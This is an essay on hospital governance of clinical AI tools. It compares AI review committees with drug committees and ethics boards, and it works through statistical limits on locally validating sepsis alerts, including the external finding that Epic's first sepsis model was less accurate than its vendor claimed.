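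Some AI tools never go through this process because they are free, cost too little, or come in an update to software the city already owns.

### AI committees

AI committees have no standard form. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a 2024 white paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on a working group from six US health systems and interviews with others. Some systems had added AI to their existing software reviews, some had built a separate process, and others had combined the two. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review of published frameworks, found six recurring steps: defining the need, managing data, assessing risk, testing, monitoring, and fitting the tool into the organization.

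North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, is a real hospital similar to the 60-bed one considering a sepsis alert. It is a critical access hospital almost two hours from the nearest large medical center, and it has no data science department. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes its AI committee's procedure but does not measure how well it works. Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder is a consultant whose firm sponsored the article.

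In early 2025 the hospital was considering an AI scribe, and physicians asked whether patients' consent to a human scribe also covered software that stored recordings on a vendor's servers. The hospital's ethics committee, which advises on patient care and is not a research ethics board, recommended telling patients about the software and asking for their consent. It also recommended a permanent AI committee. The AI committee has members from clinical care, IT, informatics, operations, compliance and medical ethics.

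A sepsis alert would go through roughly these steps.

**Intake.** North Country's request form lists the vendor, the problem to solve, the expected benefits and risks, the patient data involved, the human oversight, the cost and the person accountable for the tool. Parker and colleagues found that other hospitals get this information from the developer or from a staff member who champions the tool. Drug committees are supposed to keep the company out of the application, but an AI committee may have no other source of information.

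**Risk tier.** North Country classes a tool as clinical, operational, administrative, part of a system it has already approved, or a low-risk candidate for a fast track. The alert should not qualify for the fast track, which is for administrative tools with no part in diagnosis or care decisions. It could fit two of the other classes, because it is clinical and may also be built into the record system. North Country plans to switch to Epic in spring 2027 and expects many new AI features to come with it.

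*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) describes a different scope at UW Health in Wisconsin, where the committee covers sepsis alerts but not financial models with no clear link to care. The committee may also leave out AI in an FDA-approved device, such as a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well understood.

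North Country sends the vendor a questionnaire about how it tested the tool, whether it checked for bias, how it explains the output, and how it maintains the model and prevents drift. Compliance staff consider whether patients need to know about the tool, and IT staff trace where patient data goes. Staff can check some points themselves, such as the data terms in a contract, but they need a test to check a claim about accuracy.

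UW Health's principles call for testing a model on the health system's own live data, with clinicians checking that it predicts the right thing. Besides accuracy, the committee looks at how many alarms the model sets off, how many patients staff must examine to find one real case, and whether the model is fair and improves health.

Testing a tool locally before launch is the most expensive step, and many committees skip it or scale it back. Parker and colleagues found that some health systems had review teams of one to three people. These teams sometimes relied on the developer's performance figures and checked local performance only through informal pilots or after launch. Batchelder and Dale describe North Country's performance measures for going live but no earlier test on its own patients.

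North Country's committee can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, and it writes a summary. As conditions for approving the sepsis alert, a committee could require three months of silent running, a start on two wards only, or notice of every software update. Batchelder and Dale do not list outright refusal as an outcome, but a deferral without an end date would have the same effect.

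An AI committee may not make the final decision. At some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied, the review team or a larger governance group decided. At others, executives or whoever controlled the tool's budget did. If they still want a tool that the committee advised against, the committee may have to help find ways to reduce the risk, whereas an ethics board is never asked to do this for a study it has refused.

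**Follow-up and yearly review.** Before launch, North Country checks that staff have finished training and that the data is secure. After launch, it collects incident reports and reviews each tool every year and after major upgrades. The tool's owner reports the results, so the committee relies on information from someone who may want to keep the tool. Other health systems often did most of their monitoring during the pilot or the first weeks of use.

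Monitoring matters because some errors are hard to foresee. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, a nurse wrote that housekeeping staff had turned over a room, and an AI tool that summarized clinical notes reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient." The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), which describes this case, also reports that Intermountain aims to go from an idea to a decision in 30 days. A hospital that decides that quickly could not first run a silent trial as long as Mass General Brigham's, which lasted five and a half months.

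If a committee turns out to have been wrong to approve a tool, it can switch the tool off or ask the vendor to change it. Reporting AI safety events is voluntary under the Joint Commission's guidance, so other hospitals using the same tool may never learn why it was switched off or changed.

### A refusal at CommonSpirit

The AI committee at CommonSpirit Health, a Catholic system with 150 hospitals, decided to drop an AI scribe vendor during contract renegotiations. The vendor could not meet the system's requirements on the use of patient data, chief information officer Daniel Barchi told a hospital conference in July 2026. The American Hospital Association's account does not name the vendor or the terms in dispute.

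CommonSpirit's committee has 25 members from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the office that looks after the health system's religious mission. Privacy, cybersecurity and legal staff also take part, according to Catholic Health World. *AI at CommonSpirit*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the committee meets every two weeks. The trade publication HealthLeaders reports that a proposal goes first to councils on data management and patient concerns, then to this committee, and finally to an executive steering committee on IT.

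The case shows that the committee can stop a product, even one from a company that wants to keep a large customer. It doesn't show that the committee can recognize an inaccurate scribe, because the dispute was about data. A lawyer can find an unacceptable data clause by reading the contract, but reading it won't reveal that a scribe leaves allergies out of its notes.

By July 2026 CommonSpirit's committee had rejected 17 proposed uses, and the system had 260 active AI tools, or about 15 for every rejection. If 70% of proposals were sound, as in the earlier example, rejecting the worst 6% would raise the share of sound tools only to about 74%. CommonSpirit's true rejection rate may be higher, since a count of formal rejections misses proposals that staff withdrew, vendors fixed or earlier councils stopped. More than 70% of the proposals may also have been sound.

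*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of AI for its cancer registry, the database in which a hospital records its cancer cases, because the tool's accuracy leveled off near 80%. This is better evidence of a working test than the scribe case, because the hospital measured the tool's output and acted on the result. Registry tools are also easier to test, since staff can compare the software's entries with the patient's chart. A sepsis alert is harder to test because the hospital has to wait to see who falls ill, and treatment prompted by the alert can change the outcome.

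### How far the comparisons hold

The table lists features of AI review and whether each of the older procedures shares them.

| Feature of AI review | Drug committee | Ethics board | Public buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often has no regulator's verdict on the product | No; the FDA has approved most drugs | Yes, for many studies | Yes, for most software |
| Sets its own standard | Partly; it follows national guidance but sets local criteria | No, for federally funded research | Mostly |
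| Sorts requests by risk | Partly; most generics skip the vote | Yes; exempt, expedited and full board | Yes, in some cities |
| Can approve with conditions | Yes; restrictions on who may use a drug and where | Yes; changes to the study | Yes; contract terms |
| Needs no outside member | Yes | No | Yes |
| Others may be able to overrule a refusal | Yes; appeals, and exceptions for single patients | No | Depends on the city |
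| Must expect the product to change | No | No; the board must approve changes first | Yes |
| Can use a contract as leverage | Partly; the hospital can choose a rival drug | No | Yes |
| Reviews again after approval | Yes, after 6 to 12 months | Yes, yearly for most full-board studies | Depends on the contract |

Hospital drug committees and AI committees both decide what clinicians may use, but a drug committee chooses among drugs that the FDA has already found safe and effective for at least one use. An AI committee considering a tool that the FDA has not reviewed is more like a drug committee considering a herbal supplement, for which ASHP says hospitals may need separate policies.

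Once the FDA has found a generic equivalent to a brand-name drug, a hospital can usually substitute it without a committee vote. But nobody certifies that two sepsis models are equivalent, so a hospital that moves from Epic's first sepsis model to its second needs new evidence.

A drug's composition also stays the same after approval, so a trial from five years ago tested the same product that is sold today. Committees review drugs again because knowledge about them and the way doctors use them can change. An AI tool may itself change. After a vendor updates a sepsis alert, earlier tests apply to software that the hospital no longer runs. The comparison with drugs works best for a fixed, FDA-approved tool of the kind that UW Health may exempt.

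Ethics boards are closer to AI committees in one respect, since they often judge something that no regulator has examined, but their shared criteria are harder to apply to AI tools. Under the second criterion, reasonable risk, a board weighs the risks of the study itself but not the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. An AI committee has to consider those effects above all, because it is approving routine use. A study also ends, and its participants have usually agreed to take part, whereas a sepsis alert can run for years on patients who have never heard of it.

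An ethics board usually will not review a hospital's AI alert. The federal rule defines research as systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge, and using a tool in ordinary care does not meet that definition. Even a silent trial that only analyzes existing patient records might be exempt. Some of the board's safeguards do not depend on the activity being research and would still suit AI review, including an outside member, written reasons, approval before changes and a refusal that executives cannot reverse.

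Public buyers share the AI committee's main practical advantage, which is that the seller wants a contract. That advantage is greatest before signing and at renewal, which is when CommonSpirit used it. A 150-hospital system can also do without a vendor more easily than a 60-bed hospital that depends on one company for its entire record system.

A hospital can also enforce only the terms written into its contract. To hold the vendor of a sepsis tool to a minimum accuracy, it must choose the figure, put it in the contract with a definition of sepsis, and collect the data that would show a breach.

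## Do different institutions reach the same decision, and the right one?

Most of the evidence on consistency comes from ethics boards. For decades, American researchers who wanted to run a study at many hospitals usually needed approval from each hospital's board, though many such studies now go to a single board. Dozens of boards therefore reviewed the same protocol, and some researchers compared the boards' decisions.

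### One protocol, many ethics boards

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compared the decisions of 16 hospitals' boards that had approved the same trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part. Only three of the 16 approved consent forms contained all the basic elements listed in federal rules, such as the purpose of the research and its foreseeable risks. Six forms lacked one element, four lacked two, and three lacked three or four.

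A hospital might have a good local reason to accept consent by telephone, such as having many patients whose families live far away, but it is hard to think of one for leaving out a required element. Most of the boards in this study therefore seem to have made a mistake, and the mistakes differed between boards.

McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, surveyed the 42 centers taking part in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, and 31 replied. The review boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review, and 24 sent it to the full board. Ten did not ask for the children's agreement, and 15 required two or more consents. All the centers treated the same disease, so differences between their patients probably explain little of this variation.

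*IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes the widest spread in timing, from a survey by Elaine Larson's group at Columbia University. The group had enrolled 68 hospitals in a study of intensive care nurses' working conditions and safety. The study used staff questionnaires and existing records, and the group thought it qualified for expedited review. Most of the boards agreed, but 14 hospitals called it exempt and 12 required a full board review. Approval took from one to 303 days, and the application forms ran from one page to 31. Expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, five days longer than full reviews.

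Marjorie Speers, who then led an organization that accredits research protection programs, said in a comment on the survey that some variation is necessary because hospitals serve different patients, and some is unnecessary because boards do not know the regulations well. She thought disagreements about whether a study is exempt were mostly unnecessary.

Many other studies found similar variation. Stair and colleagues (2001) reported it among 44 boards that reviewed one asthma trial. Edwards and colleagues (2007) reviewed 26 studies of differences between ethics committees, and Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards. Neither review combines its results into one rate of disagreement, because the studies measured different things, such as days taken, forms, risk ratings or consent rules.

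The ventilation and nursing studies covered only hospitals that went on to take part, so they would have missed any board that refused the study. They therefore provide little evidence of how often one hospital approves what another refuses, though they show a good deal about how approvals differ.

### Drug committees, and the missing study of AI committees

Drug committees that work from the same list might agree more often. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) replaced its hospitals' separate drug lists (formularies) with a national one in 1997. Radomski, Good and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in Formulary Management Practices Within the Department of Veterans Affairs*, surveyed the VA's 143 medical centers in 2011 about requests for drugs outside the list, and pharmacists at 107 replied.

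All but one of those centers said they routinely used the national criteria to judge such requests, but only 38 said they followed the criteria exactly, and 24 modified them for local use. At 105 centers, the decision was made locally. Ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug outside the list, appeared on the ordinary ordering screen at 67 centers but not at the others. At eight centers, doctors could approve their own requests for another cholesterol drug, rosuvastatin, with a template or a checkbox. Elsewhere, the most common route was a formal request.

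Radomski and colleagues recorded procedures as respondents described them, so their survey did not show that similar patients received different drugs. It does suggest that hospitals still have much to decide after a central decision. If a national body approved one sepsis alert for everyone, each hospital would still choose its threshold, the wards that use it, and who responds at night.

People who run a review may also underestimate the variation among reviewers, or at least disagree about it. In the survey, 90% of physicians on the drug committees said the reviewers of these requests did not vary much from one another, compared with 69% of staff pharmacists, whose profession usually judges the requests first.

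In *Management of Hospital Formularies in Ontario*, Burke, Bowen and colleagues (2016) surveyed ten hospital organizations with 23 sites in total. Each organization had its own drug committee, although all ten served one region. Six used a standard form for new drug requests. Eight asked for evidence that the drug worked and seven for evidence on safety, but only four asked for a detailed review of individual safety studies. Seven decided by majority vote and three by informal consensus. Four approved new drugs on probation and reviewed them again after three to twelve months.

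The committees also repeated one another's work. In 2010 and 2011, four of them reviewed the blood thinner dabigatran for the same heart condition, and five reviewed a similar drug, rivaroxaban, for patients having orthopedic surgery. Burke and colleagues found that committees looked at different evidence, which makes different decisions likely, but the paper does not report whether these committees reached the same decisions.

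No published study appears to have given several AI committees the same tool and compared their decisions. Existing studies compare how committees are organized, and they show that some hospitals test tools on their own patients while others accept the developer's figures. The ethics board studies suggest that AI committees would disagree too, especially since ethics boards share federal criteria and a definition of minimal risk, while AI committees mostly write their own standards. But AI committees that all read the same vendor's slides might agree more than ethics boards do, without being any more reliable.

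### Separating local difference from noise

The rural hospital and the university hospital might disagree about the sepsis alert because their patients differ, because their committees apply different standards (one may tolerate more false alarms, for example), or by chance.

A difference in the facts is a good reason to leave the decision to each hospital. A difference in standards can also be a good reason, if the hospital has thought about and written down what its patients and staff can bear, but a difference due to chance is not.

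Studies that follow one protocol through many hospitals mix all of these together. Researchers can remove the first by sending an identical file to committees that are deciding for the same population. This is possible in Britain, where one ethics committee usually approves a study for every National Health Service site, so the committee's location should not matter.

For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 research ethics committees. It was for a real trial they were planning. Doctors differ on whether to keep feeding premature babies during blood transfusions, and the trial would compare the two practices. The national research authority helped the researchers, but the committee members did not know that other committees had the same application. The researchers standardized their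 written replies and defended the main features of the design whenever a committee challenged them.

Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected to the consent process, which would enrol a baby unless a parent opted out. Nine committees in all had raised concerns about opting out, so several accepted a process that had worried them. No committee objected to taking the trial's data from electronic patient records.

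Britain's research authority also runs exercises in which it sends the same real application to many committees. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analyzed the minutes from two of these exercises and from the premature baby trial. The committees in the exercises knew they were taking part in one and could not question the researchers. Their first verdict was either "provisional", meaning they wanted changes or clarification, or "unfavourable". The last column of the table gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the group would disagree.

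| Study under review | Committees | Approved or provisional | Unfavourable | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine for repeated urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with parents | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |

If *a* of *n* committees approve, the chance that two committees picked at random from the *n* disagree is 2*a*(*n* − *a*) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]. This is a little over 50% for an evenly split group, so the committees in the herbal medicine exercise were about as divided as possible.

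The committees' reasons differed even more than their verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, and called a theme a top theme if more than half of the committees raised it. They then scored each committee by the share of its themes that were top themes. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine study, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. This means that, on average, 65% to 77% of a committee's themes were raised by no more than half of the committees. Many of these points concerned the wording of information sheets, so a low score is not always serious.

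These designs are strong but have limits. Only 27 of the 88 committees that the authority approached for the premature baby trial agreed to take part in a blinded exercise, and those may have been the more confident ones. The design also cannot distinguish differences in standards from chance. In the premature baby trial, the refusals seem to reflect a difference in standards, because all three committees gave the same reason. In the herbal medicine exercise, Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees had refused when others with similar concerns had asked for changes.

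Researchers could test for chance variation by giving the same committee the same file twice, some months apart and with different members present. Any change in the answer would be due to chance. Researchers could also test whether committees respond to local facts by sending out files that differ only in those facts. For a sepsis alert, half of the committees could read that 6% of their patients have sepsis, and the other half that 1% do. If local judgment works as its defenders hope, fewer committees in the second group should approve. None of the studies above ran either test, and a trial with AI committees would need little more than a realistic file and twenty willing hospitals.

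### From disagreement to error

Suppose 12 committees have the same facts and the question has one right answer. If nine approve and three refuse, at least three are wrong. Even if they all agree, all 12 could be wrong.

Disagreement among AI committees would be stronger evidence of error than disagreement among ethics boards, because much of what AI committees decide can be checked. For example, a hospital can count its sepsis cases to see whether an alert catches 60% of them. Ethics boards also decide questions on which reasonable people can disagree, such as whether parents should have to opt in to a trial that compares two ordinary practices.

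To measure error directly, researchers need a file with a known flaw. Goldman and Katz tried this in 1982, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. They sent three protocols to 32 boards at major universities, and 22 boards took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Most boards objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the same defects. Accounts differ on how the boards handled the designs. The National Academies' summary describes the number that approved them as "substantial" but gives no figure.

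The chair of one of the boards replied that judging scientific design was not an ethics board's job. That objection matters for any test of this kind, because a reviewer can't be wrong about a question it was never supposed to answer. An AI committee could make the same reply if it believes the FDA or the vendor has dealt with accuracy. It might be right about its responsibilities, but then outsiders should not take its approval as evidence that the tool is accurate.

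### The fake device

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO investigators invented a medical device company, with made-up officials and a mailbox for an address. They wrote a protocol for testing its product, a device that surgeons would leave in women's bodies after an operation to help them heal. The device had no test history and matched several of the FDA's own examples of devices that pose a significant risk. Parts of the protocol were deliberately vague. The investigators also forged a medical license and résumé for the lead researcher, and falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

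They sent this to three commercial ethics boards, always by email or fax. The first asked them to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, then voted 7–0 to approve. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe." The board didn't assess the risk any further because it accepted the claim of FDA clearance, though a search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. It also never saw the animal studies that the protocol mentioned.

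Staff at the second board noticed the animal studies and asked for the results. The third board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark the incisions, and asked about the timing and place of the tests. The investigators could not answer and withdrew. An employee of the second board later called the protocol "junk". A member of the third said it was the riskiest thing he had seen there, and that the board's vote against it was also unanimous. Unanimity within a board is therefore weak evidence that the board is right, because its members read the same papers and hear the same presentation.

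The board that approved the study was Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators had modeled their device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market. Koustas (2009), *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, reports that the FDA found Coast had broken several rules in approving the study, and that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies.

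According to BioWorld, Coast defended itself by saying that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Even if true, this is weak evidence that its reviews were good. If nearly all sponsors are honest and most devices are reasonably safe, a board that approves everything can go for years without a disaster. For the same reason, a hospital's lack of AI incidents is weak evidence that its AI committee reviews tools well.

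The test shows that a working ethics board, which had approved studies of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies, can give a false approval, but it does not measure how often this happens. GAO chose boards whose initial paperwork looked light, which probably made approval more likely. Even if it had chosen them at random, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Fraud of this kind is also a special case, because AI vendors who mislead a committee are more likely to do it by choosing test patients who make their tool look good than by forging a license.

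Two details still apply to AI. The boards differed in how well they questioned the science, but all three trusted credentials. They all accepted the forged license and résumé, including the two that had seen through the device.

Before researchers can receive federal money for studies on people, they have to file a written promise to follow the rules, and the federal health department has to accept it. The department accepted the promise of the fake company, which had named as its reviewer an ethics board that GAO had also invented. Officials said that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. They had three employees for about 600 registrations and applications a month. The investigators then put the promise's official number on the company's website, and representatives of one of the boards that rejected the protocol said the number had made the company look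 credible. Hospitals could easily make the same inference about an AI scribe they find on a national registry of self-certified suppliers.

GAO also invented an ethics board, which advertised "Fast Approval!" online and in newspapers. A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired.

### Does ethics review protect people?

Catching a fake device is a narrow test of a review board. Abbott and Grady found no study that showed whether board review reduces harm to research participants, which is the larger question.

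Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched more widely for *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found 198 studies of ethics review published up to 2014. None was a controlled trial of a review procedure. About three quarters of the studies dealt with administrative processes, and only seven studied the people who had taken part in research. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of these defined either in a way that others could measure. Nicholls and colleagues concluded that the field had no agreed criteria for judging ethics review.

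The National Academies summarize two older studies that come closer to the question. In the mid-1970s Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum studied boards at 61 institutions and interviewed more than 2,000 researchers. For half of the projects, the boards made changes or asked for more information, most often about consent. On average, the boards' changes did not make the consent forms more readable or complete. Even so, at least 96% of both board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants to some extent. People can evidently be confident in a review even when it has little measurable effect, although consent forms are only one part of what a board does.

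The other study checked decisions after the fact. In the 1990s a federal committee on radiation experiments had two people read the documents for each of 125 projects that had already been approved and federally funded, most of them involving radiation. They scored the ethical problems from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). About 14% of the projects scored 4 or 5, and all of these carried more than minimal risk. The readers may have been mistaken, or stricter than most boards. But the method is inexpensive, and an outside body could use it on a sample of approved AI tools.

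GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) concluded that the responsible agencies still had not assessed whether review boards are effective, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*. The GAO report called for the health department to examine the effectiveness of the roughly 2,300 boards it oversees. A federal advisory committee then spent much of a meeting on the report, according to PRIM&R (2023), an association of research ethics professionals.

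Outside researchers have also had trouble observing review boards. Klitzman et al., in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, asked boards that review studies for many sites to let them observe meetings and interview members. Thirty-nine boards refused full participation, and 18 of those gave no reason. The four largest commercial boards declined to take part.

Ethics boards are decades older than AI committees and work under detailed federal rules. If nobody has shown that ethics boards' approvals reduce harm, the existence of an AI committee is poor evidence that a hospital's tools are safe. Hardly anyone has done a study that could detect such an effect, so review may still reduce harm.

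### One hundred committees and one unsafe tool

A simple model can show how local and central decisions fail differently, even without a measured error rate. Suppose a vendor offers an unsafe sepsis alert to 100 hospitals, and each hospital's committee has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, regardless of what the other committees decide.

On average, 100 × 0.2 = 20 hospitals adopt the alert. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the number will nearly always fall between 10 and 30. The chance that no hospital adopts the alert is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. Under local approval, it is almost certain that some patients get the bad alert and most do not.

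If one central reviewer instead decides for all 100 hospitals, with the same error rate, the average number that get the alert is still 20. But the actual number is either 100, which happens one time in five, or 0.

On these assumptions, both arrangements expose the same number of hospitals on average, so central review does better on that measure only if its error rate is lower. It might be, if the central reviewer has more staff and data. Local review limits how far one mistake can spread, and its decisions can inform other hospitals. If 80 committees reject the alert and the other 20 hear about it, the 20 have good reason to look again. A majority vote of 100 independent committees would almost never approve the alert. But hospitals rarely learn of other committees' refusals, because committees seldom publish them. For example, CommonSpirit's decision to drop a scribe vendor became public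 without the vendor's name.

Hospitals may also have different error rates. If 50 well-staffed hospitals each wrongly approve a tool with probability 0.05 and 50 small ones with probability 0.35, the average number of wrong approvals is again 20. But small hospitals will typically make 17 or 18 of them, so their patients bear most of the risk.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. Suppose all 100 committees rely on the same file from the vendor, and there is a 20% chance that the flaw isn't evident from the file, perhaps because the vendor tested the alert on unusually easy patients. Each committee approves with probability 0.9 if the flaw isn't evident and 0.025 if it is. A committee's overall chance of a false approval is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2.

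Now, one time in five, about 90 hospitals adopt the alert, and the rest of the time two or three do.

| Who decides | Average number of hospitals adopting | Standard deviation | Chance that more than half adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 committees with independent errors | 20 | 4 | Practically zero |
| 100 committees relying on one vendor file | 20 | 35 | 20% |
| One central reviewer | 20 | 40 | 20% |

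Committees that work from the same file behave almost like a single reviewer. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent reviewers, *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], where *n* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the correlation between any two reviewers' decisions. In this example *r* is 0.77, so the 100 committees give about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones.

The probabilities are invented, but institutions do rely on sellers' information. Only four of the ten Ontario drug committees regularly searched the research literature themselves. Many of the hospitals that answered California's attorney general relied on the vendor's judgment that its tool was unbiased. The three ethics boards in GAO's test made the same mistake about the same forged license. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before an outside test found that it performed poorly.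 Nobody has counted the hospitals that turned the model down, so we can't tell from this case how strongly hospitals' decisions were correlated. But they do not look like 100 independent judgments.

A committee makes its decision more independent by collecting evidence that the vendor did not supply. Suppose the vendor's file is misleading, but 30 of the 100 hospitals test the alert on their own patients, and each of those 30 still has a 0.2 probability of wrongly approving it. About 69 hospitals then adopt the alert instead of 90. About 24 hospitals refuse it and have test results that contradict the vendor's file, but the 69 adopters will benefit from those results only if somebody shares them.

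## Can an institution test an AI tool well enough to judge it?

How much a committee learns by testing a tool on its own patients depends largely on how many relevant cases the institution sees.

### What 30 sepsis cases can show

Suppose the rural hospital runs the sepsis alert silently for six months and then compares the scores with patients' records. Assume it has 6,700 emergency visits and admissions a year and 0.9% of those patients have sepsis, the rate Dutta and colleagues found at two critical access hospitals. The trial would then include about 30 sepsis cases.

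If the alert caught 24 of the 30, its sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) was 80%. But an alert that catches only 70% of cases in the long run would catch 24 or more out of 30 about one time in six. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges include the true value 95% of the time. The interval runs from about 63% to 90% for 24 out of 30, and from about 75% to 84% for 240 out of 300. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hospital needs four times as many cases to halve it.

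The university hospital could collect 300 cases in about a month. Wong and colleagues counted 1,345 cases in four months at the University of Michigan. The rural hospital would need five years, and the vendor would probably have changed the alert by then.

An alert that misses no sepsis cases in a trial could still miss some later. If *m* is the true share of cases it misses, the chance that it misses none out of *n* cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that after *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*. If the alert caught all 30 cases in the rural trial, it might still miss up to about 10% of cases in the long run. After 300 cases without a miss, the limit would be about 1%.

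The rural hospital can measure false alarms much better, because nearly all of its patients are free of sepsis. If the alert went off for 12% of those patients, as it did in Oregon, the trial would produce about 400 false alarms, or 15 a week. The interval around that 12% would be only about one percentage point either way. After six months the staff would know quite precisely how often the alert goes off falsely, but only roughly how many patients with sepsis it misses. A committee could easily judge the alert mostly by its false alarms, and so reject a useful one or keep a poor one.

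A model can also rank patients well and still mislead staff about how likely sepsis is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% risk develop the condition. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital has to learn from its own records what risk a score of, say, 25 represents. If 200 patients in the rural trial had scores near 25 and 10 of them developed sepsis, the true risk at that score could be from about 3% to 9%.

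The committee also can't reliably use the same 30 cases both to choose the alert's threshold and to test it. If it tries several thresholds and picks the one that caught 24 cases, the 80% is partly a result of that choice, and the alert will probably do worse on the next 30. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the cases and test it on the rest, which would leave the rural hospital with perhaps 15 for each.

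Testing on more cases doesn't fix two further problems. The standard research definition of sepsis requires clinicians to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. So a case that everyone missed doesn't count as sepsis, and an alert that spotted it would count as a false alarm. Results also depend on which cases the evaluators exclude. Wong and colleagues excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that had no reliable score. They set the threshold so that the alert caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all cases.

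### Testing for different groups of patients

A committee that wants to know whether the alert works equally well for men and women, or for Black and white patients, needs enough sepsis cases in each group. Suppose it wants to be able to detect a gap between catching 80% of cases in one group and 70% in another. With the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the number of cases needed in each group is about

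7.84 × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

Michigan recorded 137 sepsis cases among Black patients in four months, so it would need eight or nine months to reach 290. Oregon Health & Science University recorded 53 in more than 17 months and would need about eight years. If one in ten of the rural hospital's 60 yearly cases came from a minority group, the hospital would need nearly 50 years. The rural hospital can't do this test alone, and a large university hospital can't do it alone for some groups either.

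Wong and colleagues found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity alone made the model work better or worse. But they compared AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients and can hide differences in the share of cases an alert catches at a given threshold. Tuttle and colleagues found such a difference in 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, the alert caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69, but only 35% in patients under 34, even though its AUROC was higher for the younger group (0.87 against 0.75). Young patients tended to score low whether or not they had sepsis, so the model could rank them well even though few of them reached 25.

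The study had only 54 sepsis cases among the younger patients, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance, since the confidence interval around the 35% runs from about 24% to 49%. The alert caught 60% of cases in Black patients and 63% in white patients. With only 77 cases among Black patients, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to more than ten points.

### Epic's first sepsis model

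The study that found Epic's first sepsis model less accurate than claimed used far more data than a small hospital could collect. Epic released the model in 2018, and its information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites. A University of Michigan team, with the same first author as the later four-system study, then tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. This outside test found an AUROC of 0.63, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the results, which the team published in 2021.

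At the threshold the team tested, the alert caught 33% of the roughly 2,500 sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. It went off for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and it dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and they ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. By Epic's definition, a model could do well by recognizing patients whom doctors were already treating, and Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input.

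The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a second test of Epic's first model, on 77,000 adults. The results suggested that the model relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A committee could hardly have learned this from an AUROC on an information sheet. It would have had to ask how Epic defined a case of sepsis and when it counted the sepsis as having begun.

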